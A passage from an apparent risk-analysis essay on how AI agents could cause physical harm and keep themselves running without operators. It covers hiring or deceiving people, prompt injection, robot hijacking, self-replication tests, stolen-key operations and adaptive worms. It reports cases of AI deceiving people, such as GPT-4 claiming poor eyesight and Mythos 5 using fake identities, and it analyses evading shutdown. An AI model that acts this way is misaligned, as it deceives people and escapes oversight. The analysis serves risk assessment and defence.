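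The 2015 attack gives a rough check on that comparison. If all 225,000 customers had lost power for the full six hours, the total would be 1.35 million customer-hours. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much. (One customer can be a household of several people, so the true ratio may be somewhat smaller.)

An attacker could try to reach that scale by physically damaging critical equipment, which can take a long time to replace, or by starting a blackout that spreads and then preventing recovery. GovAI found no single technical obstacle that decides whether either approach would work. The main constraint seems to be coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

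AI agents might weaken that constraint, since they can run many intrusions at once, as Vapor Panda's agents did. But that group was spying rather than trying to control machinery. An attack on the grid would have to produce the right effect at many differently built sites at nearly the same time, and then again as engineers restored power.

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor reason to adopt costly safety measures designed specifically for it. Before AI let unskilled attackers cause such a blackout, it would probably create more serious dangers elsewhere. The strongest states may already be able to cause one, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside a war, so it is unclear how much the risk from them would rise with better AI.

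Attacks that cause $10 billion in damage look qualitatively easier, and GovAI suggests that this may be a more useful threshold. By simple proportion, $10 billion would mean about 10 million people without power for a week. In practice, each extra day does more harm once backup fuel and stored food run out, so costs don't rise in proportion to the length of an outage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also treats grid sabotage as work for well-resourced attackers. In its models, leading cyber institutions carry out the sabotage, even when the target is a regional utility with about 500,000 customers. One of the ransomware attacks it models requires only about ten people and $1 million. The French refrigeration attack suggests that not all sabotage requires well-resourced attackers. A supermarket freezer is far less protected than a grid, and ruining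 its contents takes much less skill.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually the safest response to a fault, which is why TRITON's failure led to a shutdown rather than an accident. But some systems become dangerous when they stop. An attacker may be able to cause harm just by stopping one of these, without the detailed knowledge usually needed to destroy a machine.

A ship that loses power in the open sea may drift for hours without hitting anything, but in a narrow channel the crew may have only minutes to avoid a collision. In March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power near Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge about four minutes later, killing six people. Investigators traced the failure to a loose wire rather than an attack. An attacker who cut the power at the same point could have caused the same result, but would have needed access to the ship's controls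 and good timing.

Aircraft have some margin because they can glide. In 2001, an Air Transat jet that had run out of fuel over the Atlantic glided about 120 kilometres to an airfield in the Azores, and everyone on board survived. A plane that loses its engines just after take-off has much less height and time. Aircraft makers therefore provide backup systems and separate flight controls from passengers' internet access, and there is no well-documented case of a remote attacker bringing down an airliner. (A hijacked drone is a different problem, since the attacker usually wants it to keep flying.)

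A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because it keeps producing heat, and metal in an aluminium smelter starts to solidify after several hours without power. A blood bank needs constant refrigeration. Operators of such systems need backup power and manual controls that keep essential functions running, ideally with no connection to the network an intruder has reached.

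## How can software with no body act on the physical world?

An AI agent can thaw a freezer if the freezer's controller is on the internet, but it can't carry a USB drive into a plant or adjust a relief valve with a tool. Some sceptics conclude that a program without hands can do only digital harm. The essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues against this view and names the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the science writer Michael Shermer among those who have raised objections of this kind.

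*LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Noahpinion, 2023), an essay by the economist Noah Smith, makes a serious case that language models could not directly cause human extinction. Smith listed ways humanity could die out quickly, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and killer robots, and asked how a language model could cause each one. He argued that a model can tell a person to do something but can't instruct a robot, because robots don't act by reading text. That left only advice and persuasion. He thought a determined person could already find the same advice by searching, and that if a chatbot could talk somebody into releasing a bioweapon, some human fanatic would eventually talk somebody into it too.

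About three years later, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith wrote that he had missed the important fact that language models can write code and machines run on code. He still expects AI to need people as its agents in the physical world "for years to come".

Even if he is right, an agent that needs people may be able to pay or deceive them. Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI does not pose an existential risk to humanity* (2023) takes a harder line and puts the existential risk at "precisely zero" unless AI has a body that can maintain and reproduce itself. But that is a claim about extinction. Criminals have shut hospitals using nothing but software, and an agent wouldn't need a self-sustaining body to do the same. (Whether an agent could keep its own computers running is a separate question.)

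### Connected machines

Much of the world's equipment already accepts commands over a network, so an attacker doesn't need a body to operate it. The French supermarket attackers, for example, used heaters that were already inside the freezers. Farm machinery can also be controlled remotely. In 2022, Russian troops took tractors and harvesters worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of them reached Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away, but wouldn't start because the dealer had locked them over the network.

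Smith now worries about a much larger version of this. He argues that if AI comes to write most of the software in farm machinery, a malicious update could stop the machines everywhere, and people would begin to starve within weeks. Nobody has demonstrated anything close to that. Smith points out that no company has a monopoly on AI, so farmers could probably use another company's model to repair the damage. His estimate of a few weeks also seems too short, since many countries store months' worth of grain. A stoppage of a week or two could still ruin a crop if it came at harvest time.

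An attacker can't use this channel if the machine is offline or if someone nearby can switch it to manual control. An agent needs a person or a robot to carry out any other physical task.

### Money

An agent with money could pay people to do physical work. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the shelves when it asked. The physical work went fine, but Claude ran the business badly. It sold goods at a loss, told customers to pay into an account that it had made up, and promised to deliver products in person. The shop's value fell from $1,000 to under $800.

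The experiment shows that an agent can direct physical work when people have agreed to help and somebody else has set up the payments. An agent acting alone would have to get past banks' identity checks. Lack of money doesn't always stop an agent, though. Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package without the phone number it had wanted to buy.

Software can hold cryptocurrency more easily than a bank account. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, pays its workers in stablecoins, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies that track the value of ordinary money. The agent still has to earn or steal the coins. Many exchanges check customers' identities before turning coins into cash, and the public record of transactions can help investigators follow them. An agent could also spend from a stolen bank account,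 but only until the owner or the bank noticed.

### Have agents hired people?

The best-known early case comes from OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4. The model messaged a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. However, researchers were helping the model use the website, and the job was digital.

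The most relevant evidence on physical tasks comes from RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026. Its founder claims in his profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page that it had 500,000 users within two weeks. By July the platform reported more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Sign-ups are a poor measure of work done, however. A reporter who spent two days looking for jobs there earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

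Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 jobs publicly listed on the site on 20 February. Requesters had posted 99 of them through connections meant for software rather than through the ordinary web page. A person can use those connections too, so this doesn't prove that an AI agent decided to post the jobs. The platform's labels didn't help identify agents, since it labelled the requester as human in 300 of the 303 listings. The closest thing to an agent hiring someone for a physical task was an urgent delivery job from an account called "Clawdia", but Mehta and Deshkumar can't rule out that a person was behind it.

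The same problem came up on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, but Csernatoni and Pawlak report that only about 17,000 people controlled them.

RentAHuman had many willing workers and very little completed work. The 303 jobs offered 12,049 places and attracted 50,953 applications, but requesters seem to have filled only about 295 places, or 2.4%. (Mehta and Deshkumar at one point describe 295 as the number of jobs filled or partly filled, but that can't be right because 168 of the 303 were still open.)

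In some clearly abusive listings, requesters offered people money, typically tens of dollars, to open accounts or stand in for somebody else in an identity check. Hired people could help an agent get past the controls that limit its access to money. But these jobs are easy to spot. Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm, and the platform was using none of them.

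*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), a later study, covered 779 jobs from late May, all but one on RentAHuman. Of these, 48.5% required physical action. YeckehZaare examined only what requesters asked for, not what workers did. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the jobs. Accounts labelled as agents or bots had posted 72, using only 20 names. In August, one competing site had no open jobs and another had four.

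The two studies show that people will apply for physical jobs from a requester who may be software, but neither documents an agent that decided on its own to hire someone and got a physical job done.

### Checking that the work was done

A requester who can't visit the site has to rely on evidence from the worker. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of jobs required photos, 27% required video and 11% required proof of location.

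Evidence that a hired person has done a job can be wrong or faked. Suppose an agent pays 100 people to put up a poster and asks each for a photo. If 60 do the job and send a real photo, 20 send a convincing fake and 20 send nothing, the agent has 80 photos, a quarter of them fake. That may not matter for an advertising campaign, but it matters a lot if a plan depends on one person doing a specific task. The agent could hire someone else to check, but that adds cost and delay, and gives another person a chance to become suspicious.

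People have successfully recruited others remotely to commit serious crimes. In 2025, a British court sentenced Dylan Earl to 17 years in prison for organising an arson attack on a London warehouse that stored aid for Ukraine. Russia's Wagner group had recruited him over the messaging app Telegram. An AI agent could in principle have sent messages like those from his handlers. But the recruits reportedly started the fire before the handlers had approved it, and police caught them within weeks. The handlers had little control over people they had hired online, and an agent would have the same problem.

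### How persuasive is AI?

An agent with no money might try to talk people into helping. The best evidence on how well this could work comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

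AI beat every group of human persuaders, even though they had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, had also chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat | AI's further lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
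| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

AI probably won because it could give people more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones, which would help a dishonest persuader.

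The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

This is still very different from recruiting an accomplice. The participants had volunteered for a paid study, and agreeing with their partner was legal and had almost no downside. An accomplice risks prison, has to keep a secret and may need to follow instructions for weeks. People also have an obvious reason to be suspicious of a stranger who asks for that kind of help. The harder part of recruitment is turning a refusal into a yes, and the donation results show only a limited advantage for AI there. It got only 6 percentage points more people than the canvassers did to donate anything, and much of its advantage came from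 larger gifts by people who donated.

AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no lasting effect on a new decision about donating. They didn't test whether repeated conversations, which an agent could easily attempt, would keep the effect going.

An attacker needs to persuade only a few people. If one person in 10,000 would agree to help, an agent that contacted 50,000 people would find about five helpers. But if 1% of those contacted reported it, there would also be 500 reports. Mass recruitment is therefore hard to keep secret, especially on platforms that can close the agent's account.

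A few people may need little persuading. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot companion, which encouraged him when he described his plan. The chatbot had no plan of its own and Chail was seriously ill, so the case is better evidence that software can encourage someone who is already willing than that it can recruit someone who isn't.

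### Forged instructions

An agent may not need an accomplice if it can send a worker an order that looks like part of their normal job. Because the order seems legitimate, the worker sees no crime to refuse and may carry it out carefully.

Human criminals have deceived people into moving money and goods for them on a large scale. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were AI-generated fakes. Later that year, thieves used false business identities to divert two lorryloads of tequila crossing the United States. The drivers unknowingly delivered the bottles to the wrong place.

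An agent with access to a company's email could write a convincing order because it would know the names of suppliers and the usual format of a work request. During a test, Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. There is no well-documented case of an agent causing physical damage with forged instructions on its own initiative.

The method works only if nobody verifies the request. A manager can call the supposed sender on a known number, and a company can require two people to approve an unusual order. Such checks work against AI for the same reason they work against human fraudsters, but people tend to skip them when a request seems urgent or routine.

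Companies may weaken this protection by letting AI assistants handle more of their work. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or document that an assistant reads, a technique called prompt injection, and the assistant may follow them as if they came from its user. If the assistant can also order parts or schedule repairs, a forged instruction that no employee has read might lead to physical work. Csernatoni and Pawlak discuss proposals to give agents cryptographic identities and log their actions. These would help a company check where an order came from, but an agent with a genuine identity could still be following an attacker's instructions.

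### Robots and drones

A hijacked robot would give software something close to a body. People have already taken over moving machines, mostly in tests. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek controlled a Jeep from miles away and made it lose power on a motorway with a journalist at the wheel. The manufacturer then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2024, intruders took over robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes, drove them around and shouted insults through their speakers.

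Some hijacking methods require someone to be nearby. In a 2012 test, a University of Texas team diverted a small drone by sending it false navigation signals, but the team had to place a transmitter within range, which software cannot do alone.

Some robots now use language models to turn spoken or written orders into movement, so Smith's 2023 claim that a language model can't tell a robot what to do is out of date. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tricked the models behind three robotic systems, one of them a four-legged robot, into accepting harmful commands. But there is no well-documented case of an AI agent hijacking a robot or drone on its own initiative and using it to cause damage.

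RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025) raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving as bodies for hostile AI. According to a passage quoted by The Sociable, a technology news site, the worst cases might involve robots that can move around, handle objects skilfully and run an advanced model on their own computers. Running the model on board matters because a robot that depends on a distant server stops being useful to an attacker when somebody cuts the connection.

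Few robots today have all three abilities. RAND also says that existing security practices for robots could reduce the risk if manufacturers and owners applied them properly. Accepting only verified updates makes a robot harder to take over, and a physical off switch makes it easier to stop. A hijacked robot would also need charging, probably after a few hours.

### A remote human and a software attacker

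A skilled human attacker might want to damage a plant in another country, and an AI agent might have the same goal and no human partner. Neither is at the site, but they differ in most other ways.

| | Remote human | AI agent without a human partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting to the site | Can travel there | Has to use a person or a connected machine |
| Finding help | Can ask trusted colleagues | Has to rely on strangers or people it has deceived |
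| Rehearsing | Can buy equipment and test it | Can run simulations, but needs others for physical tests |
| Doing more at once | Has to recruit and train people | Can run more copies if it has the computing power |
| Facing the police | May go to prison | Can lose its servers and accounts, but other copies may keep running |

The agent's main advantages are in digital work, such as searching thousands of networks or writing to thousands of potential recruits. The human's advantages matter most once the attack depends on something physical, and trust is especially hard for an agent to replace. A colleague of ten years may do a dangerous job without asking for proof of payment, but a stranger recruited online probably won't.

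Police can't arrest an agent, so the threat of prison doesn't deter it. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because police may also be unable to arrest a human attacker in a country friendly to the attacker. Anyone the agent hires near the plant can still go to prison and may talk to investigators.

Most attackers who use AI today combine human and AI work. GTG-1002's human operators could, in principle, have travelled, met an insider or bought a controller while Claude did the digital work. The objection that software has no body therefore applies mainly to an agent that attacks without human help, and has little bearing on the danger from people who use AI agents.

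### What an agent without a body lacks

An agent acting alone has no laboratory and no colleague to carry code across an air gap. Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, expects the AI industry to create real minds eventually, but still thinks that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, in The New Atlantis, similarly argues that intelligence is only potential power, which somebody has to turn into results in an unforgiving world. Miller and Valasek, for instance, experimented on their own Jeep, while an agent would have only manuals and simulations.

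Not having a laboratory to rehearse in matters much less when the attack is simple. An agent doesn't need to practice switching off a freezer, and if it attacks 1,000 similar controllers, it can learn from the first few failures. Rehearsal matters most for equipment that is rare, well protected or likely to fail in a way the attacker can't predict.

Finally, an agent may be unable to confirm that its attack worked. If it orders a pump to stop, the controller may report that the pump has stopped even though an engineer has restarted it by hand. The agent might check the news or look for a camera, but many failures never become public. It might also mistake a decoy for a real system. AI agents have already made the opposite mistake, as when Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for part of a simulation. A human attacker can make the same mistakes, but can ask somebody near the plant to look.

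### More robots and fewer people on site

Growing automation will probably weaken the objection over time. Smith now worries most about automated biology laboratories, where hostile software might eventually be able to carry out dangerous experiments without persuading a scientist to help. This scenario remains hypothetical and depends on laboratories removing the people who currently supply materials and check results. But such automation would also reduce an agent's other handicaps, because a laboratory that runs experiments on command would let the agent rehearse and measure the results reliably.

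This risk depends more on what robots can do than on how many there are. Factories had more than four million industrial robots in 2024, but most of them stand in one place and repeat a narrow set of movements. An attacker could use one to damage goods or injure a nearby worker, but could not send it to another site, such as a power station. A smaller number of mobile robots that can open doors and use tools would pose a greater risk.

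Remotely managed equipment will probably matter sooner, because companies have already installed so much of it. Many sites use the same controllers and are run from the same management system, so an intruder who gets into that system may not have to learn each site separately. Remote management also leaves fewer people on site to fix problems by hand.

Suppose a firm manages 10,000 pumps remotely and has 50 technicians, each of whom can visit four sites a day. If an attack forced them to reset every pump in person, the work would take 50 days. A manual switch at each site would shorten that considerably if someone nearby knew how to use it.

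## Could an agent keep itself running without its operators?

There is no well-documented case of an AI agent that found its own servers, paid for them and kept running after its operators tried to stop it. About 1,200 of the agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym test organised themselves on a message board that nobody had given them, but OpenAI supplied their computers and electricity throughout. An agent running without its operators would have to keep obtaining both on its own while people looked for it.

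### What an agent needs

An agent stops as soon as nothing is running its model. To persist, it needs access to a model, computers to run on, and money or stolen access to keep them. If there are several copies, they need a way to divide the work. The agent also has to find its next machine before defenders remove it from the current one.

Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues group these needs into five tactics that they expect a HACCA to use. Each has a bottleneck.

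| Tactic | What it requires | Main bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Establish and maintain infrastructure | Computers that can run the model, with the software and network around them | Large models need many expensive chips |
| Coordinate copies of the agent | Shared records and a way to agree who does what | Copies can get in each other's way, and an adversary may tamper with their messages |
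| Acquire computation and money | A steady income or a steady supply of stolen access | Identity checks, frozen payments and cancelled accounts |
| Evade detection and shutdown | Somewhere to continue after defenders find one copy | Each full spare copy needs its own computer, and running it can attract attention |
| Adapt and improve | The ability to change its own scaffold or retrain its model | Training is expensive, and a bad change could break or expose the agent |

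An agent with human support can manage without some of these. Its operators can rent the servers and restart it after a shutdown, though each intervention gives investigators another chance to identify them. They may also forbid it to modify itself, since they can test a new version more safely in their own laboratory. An agent without operators needs both the basic resources and the means to replace them, so its weakest ability limits how long it lasts.

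### Calling a model or holding one

Many attack agents run their scaffold on the attacker's server and send each prompt over the internet to a company's model, which returns an answer. If the company closes the account, the agent still has its tools and notes but no model to choose its next action. ARTEX can switch to another provider, but that provider can cut it off too.

If an agent has a copy of its own weights, no company can stop it by closing a model account. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Defenders have to find the machines the agent runs on, or cut off the money and network connections it depends on.

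The weights of an open-weight model are public, but a closed model's weights are kept in its developer's protected systems, where an agent using the model normally can't reach them. Developers can also limit how much data leaves a data centre, which Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues say could make stealing the weights take months instead of days. A rogue agent would therefore be more likely to run on an open-weight model, which would probably be some months behind the best closed models.

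### Hardware and payment checks

An agent that has its own copy of the weights also has to find hardware to run them on. Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues guess that the first HACCA might need tens to hundreds of H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that data centres use for AI. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip per hour, 100 H100s would cost $6,000 a day.

Honest work might not earn enough to keep the agent running. If it sold programming services using a model that anyone could download, it would compete with companies offering the same model on cheaper, legally rented hardware. Claude failed to make a profit running a small shop, even with people stocking the shelves. Theft might pay better, but it would give victims and police a reason to look for the agent.

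The weights are also awkward to move. The largest open-weight models take up hundreds of gigabytes, while the main file of WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, was under 4 megabytes. An 800-gigabyte file takes about 18 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, and most office computers couldn't run the model even if they received it.

A machine running the agent will show signs of the extra work. Its chips draw more power, and if it belongs to a cloud provider, the customer renting it is billed for the use. A company whose monthly bill for rented chips jumps from $2,000 to $60,000 will probably investigate. The agent could use less computation to attract less attention, but it would then get less done.

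Sometimes the chips aren't available. @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026), a Japanese-language article, describes an intrusion in November 2025 in which attackers using a language model gained administrator rights over a company's cloud account in about eight minutes. They then tried five times to start a powerful AI machine, but the provider had no capacity, so they had to settle for a less powerful one.

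Identity checks on paying customers are another obstacle. Large cloud providers verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and an AI agent is neither a person nor a legal entity. Some sellers of computing power accept cryptocurrency with few questions, but they have much less hardware than the big providers. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that criminals in one ARTEX campaign used live deepfakes against identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. It is unclear whether any of the attempts worked.

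The hardware limit is likely to weaken faster than the payment checks. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of two to three each year. If costs fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, the $6,000 a day would become $2,400 after one year and about $380 after three. Epoch has found that a single gaming card can run models that match the best from 6 to 12 months earlier, but that finding is based on general benchmarks, and one card wouldn't support a large group of agents working at once.

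### Tests of self-replication

Self-replication means that an agent copies itself to another computer and gets the copy running. AISI tests the parts of this process separately, with tasks such as obtaining computing power or copying a model's weights. The best models' success rate on these tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. AISI cautioned that the models were still unlikely to succeed at self-replication in real-world conditions.

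Part of the reason is that an agent has to complete every step, as in a long attack chain. If replication took five steps and each independently succeeded 60% of the time, all five would succeed about 8% of the time. Retrying may not help much, because a failed identity check can get the agent's account closed.

Results also depend on how difficult the tasks are. In AISI's April 2025 study, agents could rent servers through a cloud provider's software interface, but they failed every identity check and struggled with even moderately realistic security. The figure of over 60% predates Claude Mythos Preview and the Astra models, which would probably score higher.

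Even a perfect score on a self-copying test would fall well short of showing that an agent could keep itself running. Copying itself once takes an agent hours or days, but to persist it must keep paying for the copies and replacing those that defenders remove.

### The stolen keys that paid for more theft

The closest known case to an AI operation that covered its own costs became public on 13 November 2026. Moses reported on Amazon's security blog that the company's decoy servers had received requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The requests contained records from the agents' memory, so Amazon could read what they had been doing elsewhere.

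The agents stole API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid service such as a company's AI model. According to Cybernews, they searched for AI applications exposed to the internet, took the keys, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to run the models for their next search. The agents' records listed hundreds of targets, though some may not have lost any keys.

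Amazon called this "a self-sustaining operation", as quoted by The Vanguard USA. The description fits the way the operation paid for its models, but people still directed the agents. They told them which countries to search and in what order, to favour companies' live sites over personal projects, and to exclude government domains and anything in mainland China. Amazon has moderate confidence that several separate groups with links to China were behind the ARTEX campaigns it saw, partly because of the language of the prompts, the time-zone settings and the choice of targets.

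The agents also depended technically on other companies' models, so those companies could stop them by cancelling the stolen keys. There is no sign that the agents had chosen the goal themselves or would have resisted if their operators had ended the campaign.

The case does show that theft can remove the need for a budget. Suppose it costs $20 in model use to find a working key, and the thief can spend $100 with that key before its owner notices. Each key pays for finding five more, and the operation grows until it runs out of exposed applications. If owners capped spending at $10 per key, each key would cover only half the cost of finding another, and the operation would shrink.

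More attackers seem to be interested in this kind of theft. Clubic's article *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. The attackers' main aim was apparently to steal cloud credentials and run their own AI at the victims' expense. In one attempt, an intruder took 94 actions in under 13 minutes and requested a key to Amazon's model service. Amazon has moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent. An agent working for a criminal would request the same key, so the request is not evidence that this agent was trying to keep itself running.

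### Worms and the rare flaws they need

A computer worm persists by making copies of itself faster than people can remove them. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines how AI could help people create worms that wipe, corrupt or lock data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread in 2017. The finished worm could be ordinary software with no AI inside it, so it would not need special chips or an account with an AI company.

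They see the main obstacle as what they call an elite exploit, which spreads without any action by the user, lets the attacker run code remotely with high privileges, and works against widely used software. Most of the specialists they surveyed thought developing one was much harder than the rest of the work, in many cases by a factor of ten or more.

Such exploits are rare because a single flaw has to meet all of those conditions. Attackers can use many flaws only if somebody opens a file or they have already logged in. Others crash a program without giving the attacker control of it, or exist in software that only a few hundred companies use. If one serious flaw in ten met each of the three conditions, and the conditions were independent, only one in a thousand would meet them all. Popular software also gets more scrutiny, and firewalls now block many of the connections that older worms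 used.

The history of worms supports this explanation. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected between thousands and tens of millions of machines. Security then improved, and states have carried out the major attacks since. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked advanced exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Attackers used them in WannaCry and NotPetya within two months.

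Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment, since attackers quickly produced the worms once they had the exploits. This is persuasive evidence that the exploit was important, but weaker evidence that an amateur could build the rest of a worm, because Western governments blame North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, the scenario assumed that the models were open-weight and had no safeguards. In two direct estimates, the risk from data-damaging worms rose to roughly three to five times its previous level. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so these estimates are only a rough guide to the size of the increase.

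The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both dates now look late. Halstead and Righetti say that Mythos was far better at developing exploits than the models available during the survey. They haven't studied its exploit skills in depth, but they can't rule out that an open-weight model of similar ability would meet their threshold.

A worm may not last even if it uses an elite exploit. Once defenders identify the flaw, a single software fix can protect every machine whose owner installs it. An accidental kill switch in the WannaCry worm's code halted it after seven hours.

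### Worms that adapt

A worm containing an AI agent could spread without a highly sophisticated exploit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a laboratory worm that works out a separate attack for each machine it meets, so fixing one flaw wouldn't stop it. Because the worm runs an open-weight model on computers it has already taken over, its makers don't have to supply all the computation.

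The researchers used a model that anyone can download and kept the worm in an isolated virtual environment, according to Scientific American. Ofonagoro reports in *Researchers Build ‘AI Worm’ That Chooses Its Own Attack Path* that the worm could exploit only known flaws. The researchers also withheld the model's name and other details that would help others copy their work. The experiment is good evidence that the idea works, but it gives little indication of how far such a worm would spread among real machines that people are monitoring.

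Adaptive agents don't need top-tier exploits to spread, but they probably do need them to spread very quickly. In 2003, the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes because it sent the same tiny program to all of them. An agent has to examine each target, and even a few minutes per machine would make it far slower. The slower pace gives defenders time to respond, though an adaptive agent could enter machines that an ordinary worm would have to skip.

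A simple calculation gives the condition for growth:

R = b × d × s

Here b is the number of machines each copy breaks into per day, d is the number of days before defenders remove that copy, and s is the share of those machines that can run the model. R is the average number of new working copies each copy produces. The population grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1.

Suppose each copy breaks into two machines a day and lasts ten days, and 5% of the machines have suitable chips. R is then exactly 1. If defenders cut the ten days to five, R falls to 0.5, and a population of 1,000 copies shrinks to about one after ten generations. If cheaper models raise the share of suitable machines to 20%, R is 2 even with the faster defenders. (One copy could also control weaker machines from a distance, which would extend its reach but wouldn't give the model anywhere new to run.)

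The analysis by Halstead and Righetti concentrates on elite exploits, so slower worms like this could add risk that their estimates leave out.

### Would a rogue population survive?

Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues think early HACCAs would be unlikely to sustain themselves after a loss of control. They would struggle to cover their costs and might run out of money or computers before doing much damage. Their objectives could also drift over time, and it is unclear whether that would make them more or less dangerous. Their developers would also try to regain control or use a built-in kill switch.

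If some agents did survive, Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues consider it plausible that they would become the "roaches of the internet". They would overrun unprotected computers, but steady pressure from police and companies would keep their numbers roughly constant, so R in the calculation above would stay close to 1. They would be a costly nuisance, similar to today's cybercriminals.

There are reasons to expect worse. Large botnets (networks of hijacked computers) have lasted for years despite police action, and illegal online markets often return within months of a shutdown. Nobody can switch off every copy of a program at once, so to remove agents spread across many countries, cloud providers, police forces and governments that may distrust one another would have to cooperate.

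A new training method could also improve a rogue agent's chances. Training a leading model from scratch is far too expensive for such an agent. But if models could learn cheaply from their own experience, an agent might use its improved abilities to acquire more computers, then use those computers to improve further. It might still fall behind the leading AI companies, which could use the same method with far more hardware and no need to hide.

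A government or militia could also stop police from seizing the computers an agent runs on. Armed groups in Myanmar already shelter online scam centres in return for money, and a rogue agent might offer a similar deal. Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues call such scenarios highly speculative. The agent would need negotiating skills well beyond those in their definition of a HACCA, and its hosts would have good reason to fear it would turn on them. Major powers might also try to seize or copy it.

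The most hopeful argument is that defenders' agents would outcompete rogue agents. Both would look for the same weak machines, and every machine a defender fixes is one fewer for rogue agents to use. Defenders can inspect their own systems openly, buy chips legally and use the best closed models, while rogue agents would probably depend on older open-weight models. Criminals' agents would also compete with rogue agents for stolen keys and computers.

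This argument depends on somebody sending a defender's agent to the weak machines. A small council may not have one, and a company may hesitate to give an agent enough access to repair its network, since an intruder who took over that agent would have the same access. Rogue agents could then survive on neglected computers even if defenders removed them everywhere else. Defenders' hardware advantage seems large enough to make a worldwide takeover by early rogue agents unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that defenders could remove every copy.

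Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues also worry that agents may become difficult to shut down soon after the first one can sustain itself. To give warning, a test would have to run for weeks or months in a realistic simulation, with the agent paying its own bills while simulated providers closed its accounts and defenders removed its copies.

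## How much harm could follow, and can defenders keep up?

The most expensive cyberattack on record used no AI. In June 2017, Russian military hackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a tax program that many Ukrainian businesses used, and sent its customers an update that installed NotPetya. This malware copied itself from machine to machine and scrambled data beyond recovery. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

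The NotPetya worm spread far beyond Ukraine because foreign companies had offices there. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and reinstalled about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days. It could rebuild its user accounts only because a power cut had disconnected a machine in Ghana that held the last good copy of them. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the state oil firm Rosneft. Unlike a worm, an AI agent could check whose network it has entered, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face show that it may continue the attack anyway.

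### Mass destruction of data

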